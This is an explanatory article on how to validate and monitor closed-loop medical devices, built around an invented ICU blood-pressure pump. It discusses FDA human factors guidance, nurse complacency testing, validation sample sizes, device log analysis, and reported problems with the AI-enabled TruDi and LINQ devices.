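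The final test, called *validation*, is normally done in simulated use so that the manufacturer can try every critical task. The FDA says that some errors related to automation may also call for tests in the clinic. A simulation can't reproduce three months of uneventful night shifts. But in the clinic, researchers can't disconnect a real patient's arterial line to see what the nurse does, and natural faults are rare. If the arterial signal failed once in 50 patient-days, a study of 200 patient-days would include about four failures.

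The clinic is therefore a better place than a simulation to observe habits. Researchers can record how often nurses look at the pump, whether they still compare the arterial pressure with the cuff reading in the third month, and whether they can name the mode when someone asks at 4 a.m. They can then check whether nurses in the simulation behave the same way.

### How the choice of tasks affects what a test finds

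*A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* (Wan, 2026) reports a test of an ordinary infusion pump, with no closed loop, in a simulated intensive care unit. Twelve nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin were trained on the pump, then carried out 12 operating tasks and used the manual to answer seven questions. The researchers recorded 36 failures, 9 near-misses and 79 operations that nurses completed with difficulty. Yet in a questionnaire the nurses rated the pump's ease of use at 6.3 out of 7 and thought programming errors unlikely, so a manufacturer who relied on their answers would have missed most of the problems.

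| Operating tasks | Failures |
|---|---|
| Fitting the clamp and handle and mounting the pump | 13 |
| Programming an infusion (four tasks) | 20 |
| Dealing with an air bubble alarm and a power alarm (two tasks) | 1 |
| The other five tasks | 2 |

Over a third of the failures came from mounting the pump, a task that a study of programming alone would have left out, but the researchers rated the risk from those failures as low. The results for alarms are more worrying. Across the whole session, the researchers counted seven failures to notice or fix an alarm. The two alarm tasks produced only one failure in 24 attempts, so at least six of the seven happened while nurses were doing something else.

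The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. The researchers didn't warn nurses that the two alarms were coming, but the instruction for each task was to address "the current alarm", so nurses didn't have to notice the alarm themselves. During the other tasks, nobody pointed the alarms out. According to the interviews, four of the 12 nurses failed to notice active alarms.

The questions about the manual also revealed problems that the operating tasks could not. Of the ten nurses with complete recordings, only five correctly found the uses that the manual prohibits, such as giving insulin, and six correctly found the alarm levels and their colours.

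None of the 19 tasks involved leaving the pump alone for a while or predicting what it would do next. That was reasonable for a pump that only follows its settings. A manufacturer who reused these tasks for a closed-loop pump would test programming but not supervision, which is most of the nurse's job with that kind of pump. A supervision task might be "look after these two patients for three hours", with no instruction to do anything to the pump.

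### Why an early fault misses complacency

A nurse watches a device closely when it is new to them and the room is full of cameras. Suppose the nurse looks at the invented pump every two minutes at first. If a silent fault starts at a random moment, the nurse's next look comes one minute later on average and two at most. After weeks without trouble, the same nurse may look every 20 minutes, so the average wait is ten minutes and half of all faults go unseen for longer than that. If the limit for noticing is ten minutes, every nurse would pass a test in which the fault starts at minute five, although half would miss the limit on the ward.

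A better session lasts several hours, and the pump works properly for most of it. The nurse has real work to do at a second bed. The fault comes late, and its timing varies between sessions so that nurses can't warn each other when to expect it. Each nurse gets only one fault, because anybody would start checking after the first one. Some sessions have no fault at all, which lets researchers count how often nurses take over from a pump that is working correctly.

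Even three hours is short compared with months on a ward. Nurses who have already used the pump in a clinical study would make better participants than newcomers, but an entirely new product has no such users. The manufacturer can partly make up for the lack of experienced users by having nurses work several fault-free sessions on different days before the test session.

The FDA recommends designing both the test scenarios and the follow-up surveys to detect complacency and automation bias. The scenarios are likely to be more useful, because people may not know how rarely they looked at a screen, and those who do may not want to admit it.

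### Training with failures

The FDA advises that test participants receive the same training as real users. It also suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency, automation bias, failed alarms and automation failures during practice. On the invented pump, an instructor could let a trainee supervise a steady pressure of 70 mmHg for an hour, then reveal that the transducer slipped 20 minutes ago. A trainee who missed the slip would have a reason to check the transducer's height in future.

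This kind of training can distort a test. A nurse who practised with a slipped transducer in the morning will look for one in the afternoon, so the test should come weeks later, or at least after the longest gap that new users would normally have. The test should also use a different fault, because otherwise it may only measure whether nurses remember the lesson.

Training could also make nurses trust the pump too little. A nurse who sees it fail five times in a day may come to expect failures and take over when nothing is wrong. A manufacturer can check for this by comparing nurses' trust with the pump's actual reliability before and after the course.

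### What to measure and how to score it

| Measure | How to obtain it | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the mode | Ask what the pump is doing now | The nurse describes its behaviour, in any words |
| Predicting the next action | Ask what the pump will do if the pressure falls by 5 mmHg | The direction of the change in rate |
| Frozen-simulation questions | Stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask | The answer matches the recorded state, within a margin set beforehand |
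| Time to notice | Time from the first available sign to a specific remark or action | Within the limit; a glance doesn't count |
| Time to correct takeover | Time from the same sign to an action on a list that clinicians have approved | Within the limit; a fast wrong action is a failure |
| Trust compared with reliability | Ask how often in 100 cases the pump would cope without help | Close to the figure from bench tests |

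Some nurses will predict correctly by luck. If the possible answers are that the rate will rise, fall or stay the same, guessing is right a third of the time. With $x$ for the share of correct answers, the share of nurses who really knew is roughly

$$\frac{x - \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{3}}$$

If 10 of 15 nurses answer correctly, only about half of them knew the answer, because some guessed correctly. Researchers should also ask the question in more than one mode, because a nurse who always expects the rate to rise would get a perfect score in Automatic mode.

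Freezing the simulation to ask questions is a method from aviation research. The questions can cover each part of situation awareness, such as the current rate, whether the patient needs more drug than an hour ago, and how long the syringe will last. Researchers blank the screens so that the nurse can't read the answers from them. A question about the mode makes the nurse think about the mode, so researchers should first freeze the simulation after the fault whose detection they want to time. If they freeze it earlier, they should ask only about the other patient.

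Average times can hide slow responses. Wan reports that nurses completed all the operating tasks within three minutes (180 seconds), but this is true only of the mean times. Setting up an infusion by drip rate took 150 seconds on average, but the slowest quarter of nurses took about 191 seconds or more. An average is even more misleading if it leaves out people who never notice a fault. If 12 nurses notice a fault after two minutes on average and three never do, the result is that only 12 out of 15 noticed it, even if two minutes is a good time.

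A single trust score can hide a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose bench tests show that the invented pump corrects 98 of 100 falls in pressure in Automatic and none in Hold. A nurse who expects it to correct 90 in either mode underestimates it by 8 in Automatic and overestimates it by 90 in Hold. Since the pump is nearly always in Automatic, an average over a typical day would make this nurse seem well informed. Researchers should ask about each situation separately, including those in which the pump can't correct a fall in pressure.

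### A three-hour scenario for the invented pump

This scenario tests whether the label "RATE FIXED, NOT ADJUSTING" prevents the confusion that "RUNNING" caused when the signal returned but the pump stayed in Hold. One nurse looks after two simulated patients. The pump at the first bed controls a computer model's blood pressure, with a target of 70 mmHg.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The nurse takes over the patients. The pump is in Automatic at 12 mL/h |
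| 0:00–2:10 | The pump corrects two brief dips in pressure. The nurse has drugs to prepare and a dressing to change at the second bed |
| 2:10 | A researcher playing a colleague flushes the arterial line. The pump enters Hold and sounds an alarm, which the colleague silences. The signal returns, and the colleague mentions having flushed the line and leaves |
| 2:15 | The patient begins to need more norepinephrine, and the pressure falls by 1 mmHg a minute |
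| 2:25 | The pressure would now be 60. The simulation freezes for questions |

Suppose clinicians have decided that a patient's blood pressure must not fall below 55 mmHg. If nobody acts, it will reach that level at 2:30. Norepinephrine takes three to five minutes to work, so the nurse has to respond by 2:25. The monitor's alarm sounds only when the pressure drops below 60, so a nurse who waits for it will respond too late.

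| Measure | The nurse passes by |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Showing by 2:22 that they know the pump isn't adjusting the rate |
| Correct takeover | Checking the patient and the signal, then setting a higher rate in Manual or restarting Automatic, by 2:25 |
| Effect on the patient | Keeping the simulated pressure at 55 or above when the pump and model run on after the questions |
| Naming the mode | Describing correctly what the pump is doing at the freeze; "holding the pressure" is wrong for Hold |
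| Prediction | Saying correctly what it would do if the pressure fell by another 5 mmHg |
| Trust | Expecting a pump in Hold to correct no more than 5 of 100 falls |

The third row guards against a response that looks right but is too weak. For example, a nurse might press Automatic at 2:24, and the controller might then raise the rate too slowly to keep the pressure above 55.

Taking over is a critical task, so the test should not have a pass mark such as 14 out of 15. A single failure may reveal a flaw that will affect many other nurses. The researchers should ask each nurse who fails what they saw and what they thought it meant. If several heard that the line had been flushed and assumed the pump had restarted, the remedy is probably a reminder when the signal is back but the pump is still in Hold. The manufacturer would then have to repeat the test with new nurses. Other groups would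 face different faults, such as the slipped transducer.

### What 15 nurses can show

American validation tests commonly use at least 15 people from each group of users. If a problem affects a share $p$ of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among $n$ people is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a problem affects 10% of users, the chance that at least one of 15 test participants encounters it is $1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 0.79$. If it affects 5%, the chance is $1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$.

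The same formula shows what a perfect result means. If the true failure rate were $p$, all 15 nurses would succeed with probability $(1-p)^{15}$. Setting this to 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result, gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

No failures among 15 nurses is therefore still compatible with a true failure rate of about 18%.

| Nurses tested | Chance of seeing a 10% problem | Chance of seeing a 5% problem | Chance of seeing a 1% problem | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
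|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 34% | 8% | 31% |
| 15 | 79% | 54% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 26% | 10% |
| 59 | over 99% | 95% | 45% | 5% |

Wan cites earlier research in which five to eight participants were enough to detect 80–90% of usability problems. Eight people would find 90% of problems only if each problem affects about a quarter of users. Misreading a menu may be that common, but a much more serious problem, such as failing to notice a silent fault at night, may be rarer and so easier to miss in a small test.

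Repeating the fault doesn't remove the limit. Fifteen nurses who each face it five times don't provide 75 independent results, because they are on their guard after the first. Nurses also can't stand in for physicians. The FDA's general human factors guidance still calls for tests with representative users from each distinct group, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

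After a clean result, a manufacturer can reasonably claim that the design has no flaw that causes a large share of trained nurses to fail under the test conditions, but not that nurses on a ward will nearly always succeed. The 18% figure also holds only if the participants are a random sample of users and the laboratory is as demanding as the ward. Volunteers in a quiet room probably do better than nurses on a ward.

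### When safety depends on the user stepping in

If the instructions for a closed-loop device tell the user to recognise a dangerous situation and intervene, the FDA wants test results showing that relying on the user adequately controls the risk. The invented pump's message to check the patient and set the dose by hand is one such instruction. The guidance does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

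Fifteen successes may not be enough. Suppose again that the arterial signal fails once in 50 patient-days, and that the patient comes to harm whenever the nurse doesn't take over correctly. If nurses failed to do so 18% of the time, a patient would be harmed about once in 280 patient-days, or every four weeks in a unit with ten such patients. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the test couldn't rule out 18%.

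The manufacturer could test more nurses, but showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 nurses with no failures. At three hours each, that is 177 hours of simulation for a single fault. It is usually better to design the device so that the patient's safety depends less on the nurse's response. If the device holds a recent rate, and this keeps the patient safe until the next routine check in nine cases out of ten, harm would occur at most once in about nine months in the same unit. Engineers can test that protection on thousands of simulated patients overnight, although the result depends on how realistic the model is.

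### The FDA's 2026 guidance on human factors information

A separate guidance document covers how much of this evidence a manufacturer sends to the FDA. According to the Federal Register's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), the agency announced the final version on 29 May 2026, with a transition period until 1 August. The guidance, which like the closed-loop guidance isn't binding, sorts applications into three categories.

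| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with no change to its interface, users, uses, surroundings, training or labelling | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No critical task is new or affected, or there is a good reason not to send new test data | The above, plus that reason, descriptions of the users and interface, and known use problems |
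| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and test data are needed | A full report with the use-related risk analysis and the validation test |

A manufacturer finds the category by answering up to four questions, which the FDA calls decision points. Point A is whether the device is a modification of an existing one. For modified devices, point B is whether the change affects anything listed under Category 1. Point C is whether a new device has critical tasks, or whether a modification adds or affects any. In the 2022 draft, a "yes" at point C led straight to Category 3. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) identifies the new point D as the notable change. At point D, the manufacturer considers the interface's history of use, its complexity and how well existing safeguards work before deciding whether to send test data.

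In one of Fiala and Maiorana's examples, a new single-use blade for drawing a drop of blood falls into Category 2 because, although it has critical tasks, it is simple and resembles products with many years of use. In another, an implanted infusion pump whose programmer changes from a monochrome screen to a colour touchscreen falls into Category 3 because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors.

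The guidance also has examples for an automated insulin controller and for a stereotaxic navigation system, which helps surgeons locate their instruments inside the body (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). In the insulin example, the manufacturer adds children to the intended users without changing the interface (Chen, 2026, *FDA Human Factors Final Guidance 2026*). Adding children still raises questions about complexity and the severity of harm. A screen that an adult uses safely may confuse a child, and the same wrong dose may do the child more harm. This suggests that the manufacturer needs new test data.

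The navigation example probably involves augmented reality, which *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance* (Strochlic, 2026) lists among the novel interfaces in the new examples. If a manufacturer moved the image from a monitor to a headset, the interface would change (B), and finding the tip of the instrument would be an affected critical task (C). Surgeons would have little experience with the headset (D), so the case for Category 3 would be strong. A test would have to include moments when the displayed position is wrong, because surgeons may trust an image more when it seems to lie on the patient than when it is on a monitor.

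The invented pump would almost certainly be in Category 3 because it is new, it has critical tasks, and nurses have to program and monitor it. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* reports that the FDA lists infusion pumps among the device types with known use errors. Other cases will be harder to judge. Fiala and Maiorana explain that the agency has declined to define a complex interface because complexity depends on the users and setting. Lenz asks whether a long record of safe use could excuse manufacturers from submitting test data for even a complex device, and the guidance doesn't settle this.

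The categories determine what a manufacturer submits, but they don't lower the standard of testing, as Fiala and Maiorana confirm. The agency recommends keeping the human factors records whether or not the application includes them. Lenz expects reviewers to sometimes ask for test results that the manufacturer left out, and inspectors may look at them too.

A manufacturer of a closed-loop device could most easily choose the wrong category when it updates the software. One of the FDA's examples of Category 1 is a better algorithm for detecting lesions in the gut, which leaves the interface unchanged. A new control algorithm for the invented pump might also leave every screen unchanged. But if the pump now corrects a low pressure in three minutes instead of six, a nurse who knows the old version will still expect it to take six. The FDA recommends that the labelling of a closed-loop device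 describe how quickly it reaches its target and what limits its delivery, so this change would alter the labelling and take the update out of Category 1. The manufacturer would then have to consider whether the change affects a critical task, and could start by repeating the prediction questions with nurses who have used the old version.

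## Finding misunderstandings once the device is in use

Some misunderstandings will not appear in a test with 15 nurses but will occur on the wards. The manufacturer can find many of them in the device's log, provided someone decided beforehand what to record.

### What to record

The FDA recommends that a closed-loop device log its variables and settings, every change of mode (including entry into fallback), the number of adjustments and clinician interventions, and everything users enter. The log should let investigators find the root cause of a failure or injury, and manufacturers can use it when they report incidents to the agency.

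To help find misunderstandings, the pump's log also needs to record the text on the screen at each moment, because the nurse relied on it. The log should include key presses that had no effect, which a programmer might discard because nothing changed. The pump's clock has to match the monitor's. If they differ by two minutes, a nurse who responded to an alarm can appear to have acted before it sounded.

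Four patterns are worth searching for, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | What the nurse may have misunderstood | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An override that the nurse soon reverses | What the override would do | The nurse only needed a short pause, for example to draw blood |
| Several mode changes within a minute | Which mode does what | The nurse was showing a colleague how the pump works |
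| A long delay after a message | That the message called for action | The nurse was already treating the patient in another way |
| An alarm silenced with no further key press | What the alarm meant | The nurse fixed the cause away from the pump |

### One night's log from the invented pump

In this invented log, the target is 70 mmHg until someone changes it.

| Time | Event | Mode afterwards | Mean pressure (mmHg) |
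|---|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | Arterial signal fails, alarm sounds | Hold | No reading |
| 22:11 | Someone silences the alarm | Hold | No reading |
| 22:13 | Signal returns | Hold | 70 |
| 22:31 | Up arrow pressed three times, no effect | Hold | 62 |
| 22:32 | Manual pressed, then Automatic; all four restart questions answered in six seconds | Automatic | 62 |
| 22:33 | Up arrow pressed four times, target now 74 | Automatic | 62 |
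| 22:45 | Down arrow pressed four times, target now 70 | Automatic | 73 |

The signal came back two minutes after the alarm was silenced, so somebody had most likely flushed the line or reconnected a cable. Silencing the alarm was probably not neglect, although it looks like it.

The next 18 minutes are more worrying; the pump had a good signal but stayed in Hold while the pressure fell by 8 mmHg. The three presses of the up arrow at 22:31 are the log's best evidence of mode confusion, because the arrow does nothing in Hold and few people would press it three times if they knew that. The nurse probably thought the pump was in Automatic or Manual. Six seconds is also too short to compare the arterial pressure with a cuff reading, which is needed to answer the first restart question.

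The nurse may have raised the target to get more drug into the patient quickly, or a doctor may have asked for 74 and then changed the order. Someone has to ask the staff which it was, preferably within a day or two, while they still remember. "What did you think the pump was doing at 22:31?" is a better question than "Why didn't you restart it?", because staff who expect blame have a reason to say little.

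A single episode doesn't prove anything about the design, so the manufacturer also has to count how often the mistake could have happened and how often it did. Suppose the arterial signal returned 400 times across a hospital while pumps were in Hold, and in 90 of those cases the pump stayed in Hold for more than ten minutes. That is 22.5% of the opportunities for this mistake. The manufacturer can compare this percentage between wards, or before and after adding a reminder. The percentage is a better basis for comparison than the count of 90, which would rise if the hospital bought more pumps.

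Automation bias is much harder to detect from logs. On a night when the transducer has slipped, the log shows a pressure of 70 mmHg and no interventions, just as it would if the transducer were in place. Adding the monitor's cuff readings helps, since a steady gap of 7 mmHg between the cuff and the arterial line would reveal the fault. The readings would also show how often nurses take a cuff pressure.

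### The TruDi reports

Without logs, investigators have to rely on incident reports, which can raise a suspicion but rarely confirm or rule it out. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, describes what happened after Acclarent added machine learning to the system in 2021.

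By then, the device had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, the agency has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of instruments inside the patient's head. In one reported case, fluid from around the brain leaked through the patient's nose, and in two others, patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

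Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when an adverse event happened, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the suits' claims.

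The rise from eight reports to at least 100 looks damning, but the two periods differ in length. The reports came to a little under 3 a year before the change and about 25 a year after it, roughly a ninefold increase. The number of reports in a year is

$$R = N \times p \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of operations, $p$ the chance of a problem in each, and $r$ the chance that someone reports it. If surgeons used the system three times as often and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, $R$ would rise ninefold with no change in $p$. The reports don't give $N$ or $r$. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and warns that reports often lack detail and can't establish blame on their own.

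Other parts of the software changed too. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that one software version displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The possible harms included a fluid leak and damage to the base of the skull. The record lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI. The recall notice also included a request for hospitals to report any problems, which could itself have raised $r$. The curette fault doesn't obviously explain the two strokes, since both lawsuits concern operations that widen the sinus with a balloon. But it shows that the screen could show an instrument in the wrong place for reasons that may have had nothing to do with machine learning.

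According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Locating the instrument tip could be a separate task. If so, either task could fail while the other worked properly. The system could show the tip in the wrong place, or the AI could mislabel an artery.

Suppose a scan after the operation shows that the instrument injured an artery at a particular point. A log of the position the system displayed, and of its confidence in that position, would have considerably narrowed down the possible causes.

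| Log at the moment of injury | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Tip displayed away from the artery, high confidence | The system was wrong and had no sign of it |
| Tip displayed away from the artery, low confidence that the screen didn't show | The display hid a known uncertainty |
| Tip displayed away from the artery, low confidence shown | The surgeon missed the warning or went on despite it |
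| Tip displayed at the artery | The position was right, but the surgeon didn't see it, didn't believe it or had no time to react |

In a court hearing, one patient's lawyer said the surgeon's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". This fits the first two rows and could also fit the others. Engineers would also need the recorded scans and sensor signals to find out whether the AI was responsible. They could then replay the operation with the machine learning switched off and see whether the error disappeared.

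### Heart monitors and "user confusion"

The same investigation found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, which are implanted under the skin, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. The company said that some of the others came from problems displaying data, not from the AI, but it declined to explain each case fully.

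If Medtronic is right, the algorithm worked well, but the product as a whole worked less well. A rhythm that the software detects but the doctor never sees helps the patient no more than one the software misses. An investigation should therefore start with the "user confusion". The company would need to know what the screen showed, how the user interpreted it, and how many other users interpreted it the same way. The manufacturers who blamed pump overdoses on human error did not investigate further either.

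Sixteen reports are also weak evidence of how often the monitors miss something. Someone can report a missed rhythm only after discovering it by other means, and most errors with medical devices probably go unreported. *Medical device errors in intensive care units and patient safety* (Ziaudeen, Jesiah and Dakshinamoorthi, 2026) cites a study in which observers examined 133,601 infusions and found at least one error in 60% of them, mostly in labelling, use of the drug library or the infusion rate. Few of these errors would have been reported to a regulator.

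### What the 43% refers to

Recalls are better documented than incidents, but the best-known figure about them is easy to misread. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls. Of the recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance.

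The 182 recalls involved only 60 AI devices, or 6.3% of the total, so the 43% figure is not the share of devices recalled. The researchers estimate that about 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of AI devices had any recall? | 60 of 950, or 6.3% |
| What share of devices have a recall in their first year? | About 3.4% |
| What share of recalls came in a device's first year? | 79 of 182, or 43% |

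The 43% is about double the figure reported for all devices cleared by the same route, which is a reason to watch new AI devices closely. But part of the difference may come from the age of the AI devices. A device cleared six months before the search could only have had an early recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge limited follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year and specialty. That supports testing before release, although the study can't prove that a test would have prevented the recalls.

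The study counted 182 recalls of devices that contain AI, whatever the fault, and 27 of them were for physical or biochemical hazards. It has no category for misunderstandings. It also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so it would miss an update that reworded a confusing screen.

### How an update can make an experienced user wrong

An update can improve a device and still make it more dangerous when used by clinicians who know the old version. Suppose new software raises the share of true alarms on a monitor from 9% to 46%. A nurse who has learned that nine in ten alarms are false will keep responding slowly, and nearly half of those slow responses will now be to real events.

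The same applies to the earlier example, in which an update makes the invented pump correct low pressure in three minutes instead of six. Before the update, it was normal for pressure to still be low after four minutes. Now it suggests that the drug isn't reaching the patient or that the patient is getting worse, but the nurses most familiar with how the pump used to behave are the most likely to wait for it to correct the pressure.

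The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) covers planned updates to devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes each change in advance, including its risks and how the company will test it. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly. This could apply to a version of the pump with a learned controller, but not to one that runs a simple formula.

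The FDA wants the labelling to say that the device uses machine learning and has such a plan, so users know that updates may change its performance, inputs or how to use it. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, how the device now performs, the data and evidence behind the change, and how users will hear about it, such as through a version history. It shouldn't describe changes that aren't yet in the user's version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the plan should cover monitoring in real use and the conditions for returning to the old version.

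The guidance also lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including how users will see the version number when they review the device's output, whether users can decline an update, and how the company will track adverse events for each update. Tracking adverse events this way would have helped with TruDi. Reports sorted by software version, with the number of operations for each, would at least have shown whether the rate of problems rose when the AI was added.

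The guidance allows for update plans in which a device adapts to one hospital or even one patient. Two identical pumps could then behave differently on neighbouring wards, as the pumps with the "BOL" button did at the British hospital.

### Announcing a change at the bedside

Labelling and release notes mostly reach the people who buy and maintain the device. A nurse is unlikely to read a version history, and an entry such as "improved control performance" wouldn't help much. The bedside message should give the old behaviour, the new behaviour and what to do differently. On the invented pump, it might read "NEW: LOW PRESSURE SHOULD RECOVER IN 3 MIN (WAS 6). IF NOT, CHECK PATIENT AND LINE." Changes that don't affect what the nurse expects or does can stay in the release notes.

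The message also has to reach every user. If a unit has 10 pumps and 60 nurses, and each pump stops showing the message once someone presses "OK", at most 10 nurses will see it. The pump could show it once to each nurse who logs in. Without logins, it could show the message at the start of every shift for a month, though by the second week most people will dismiss it unread.

A reminder when the change matters would probably work better. If the pressure is still low after three minutes, the pump can display "RECOVERY SLOWER THAN EXPECTED. CHECK PATIENT AND LINE." Then a nurse who missed or forgot the announcement doesn't need to know which version is running.

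The hospital should install the update on all of a unit's pumps on the same day, because otherwise a nurse with two patients may have to remember how two versions behave. It should never update a pump that is treating a patient. Technicians also need to check that the alarms still work after the update.

The manufacturer can then use the log to check whether nurses have adjusted to the new timing. Before the update, the manufacturer measures how long nurses wait before checking or taking over when the pressure stays low. If they waited six minutes then and still do a month after the update, the announcement has failed, even if every nurse pressed "OK". The manufacturer can improve the message or undo the update. Undoing it changes the pump's behaviour again, so nurses who learned the new timing will need another message.
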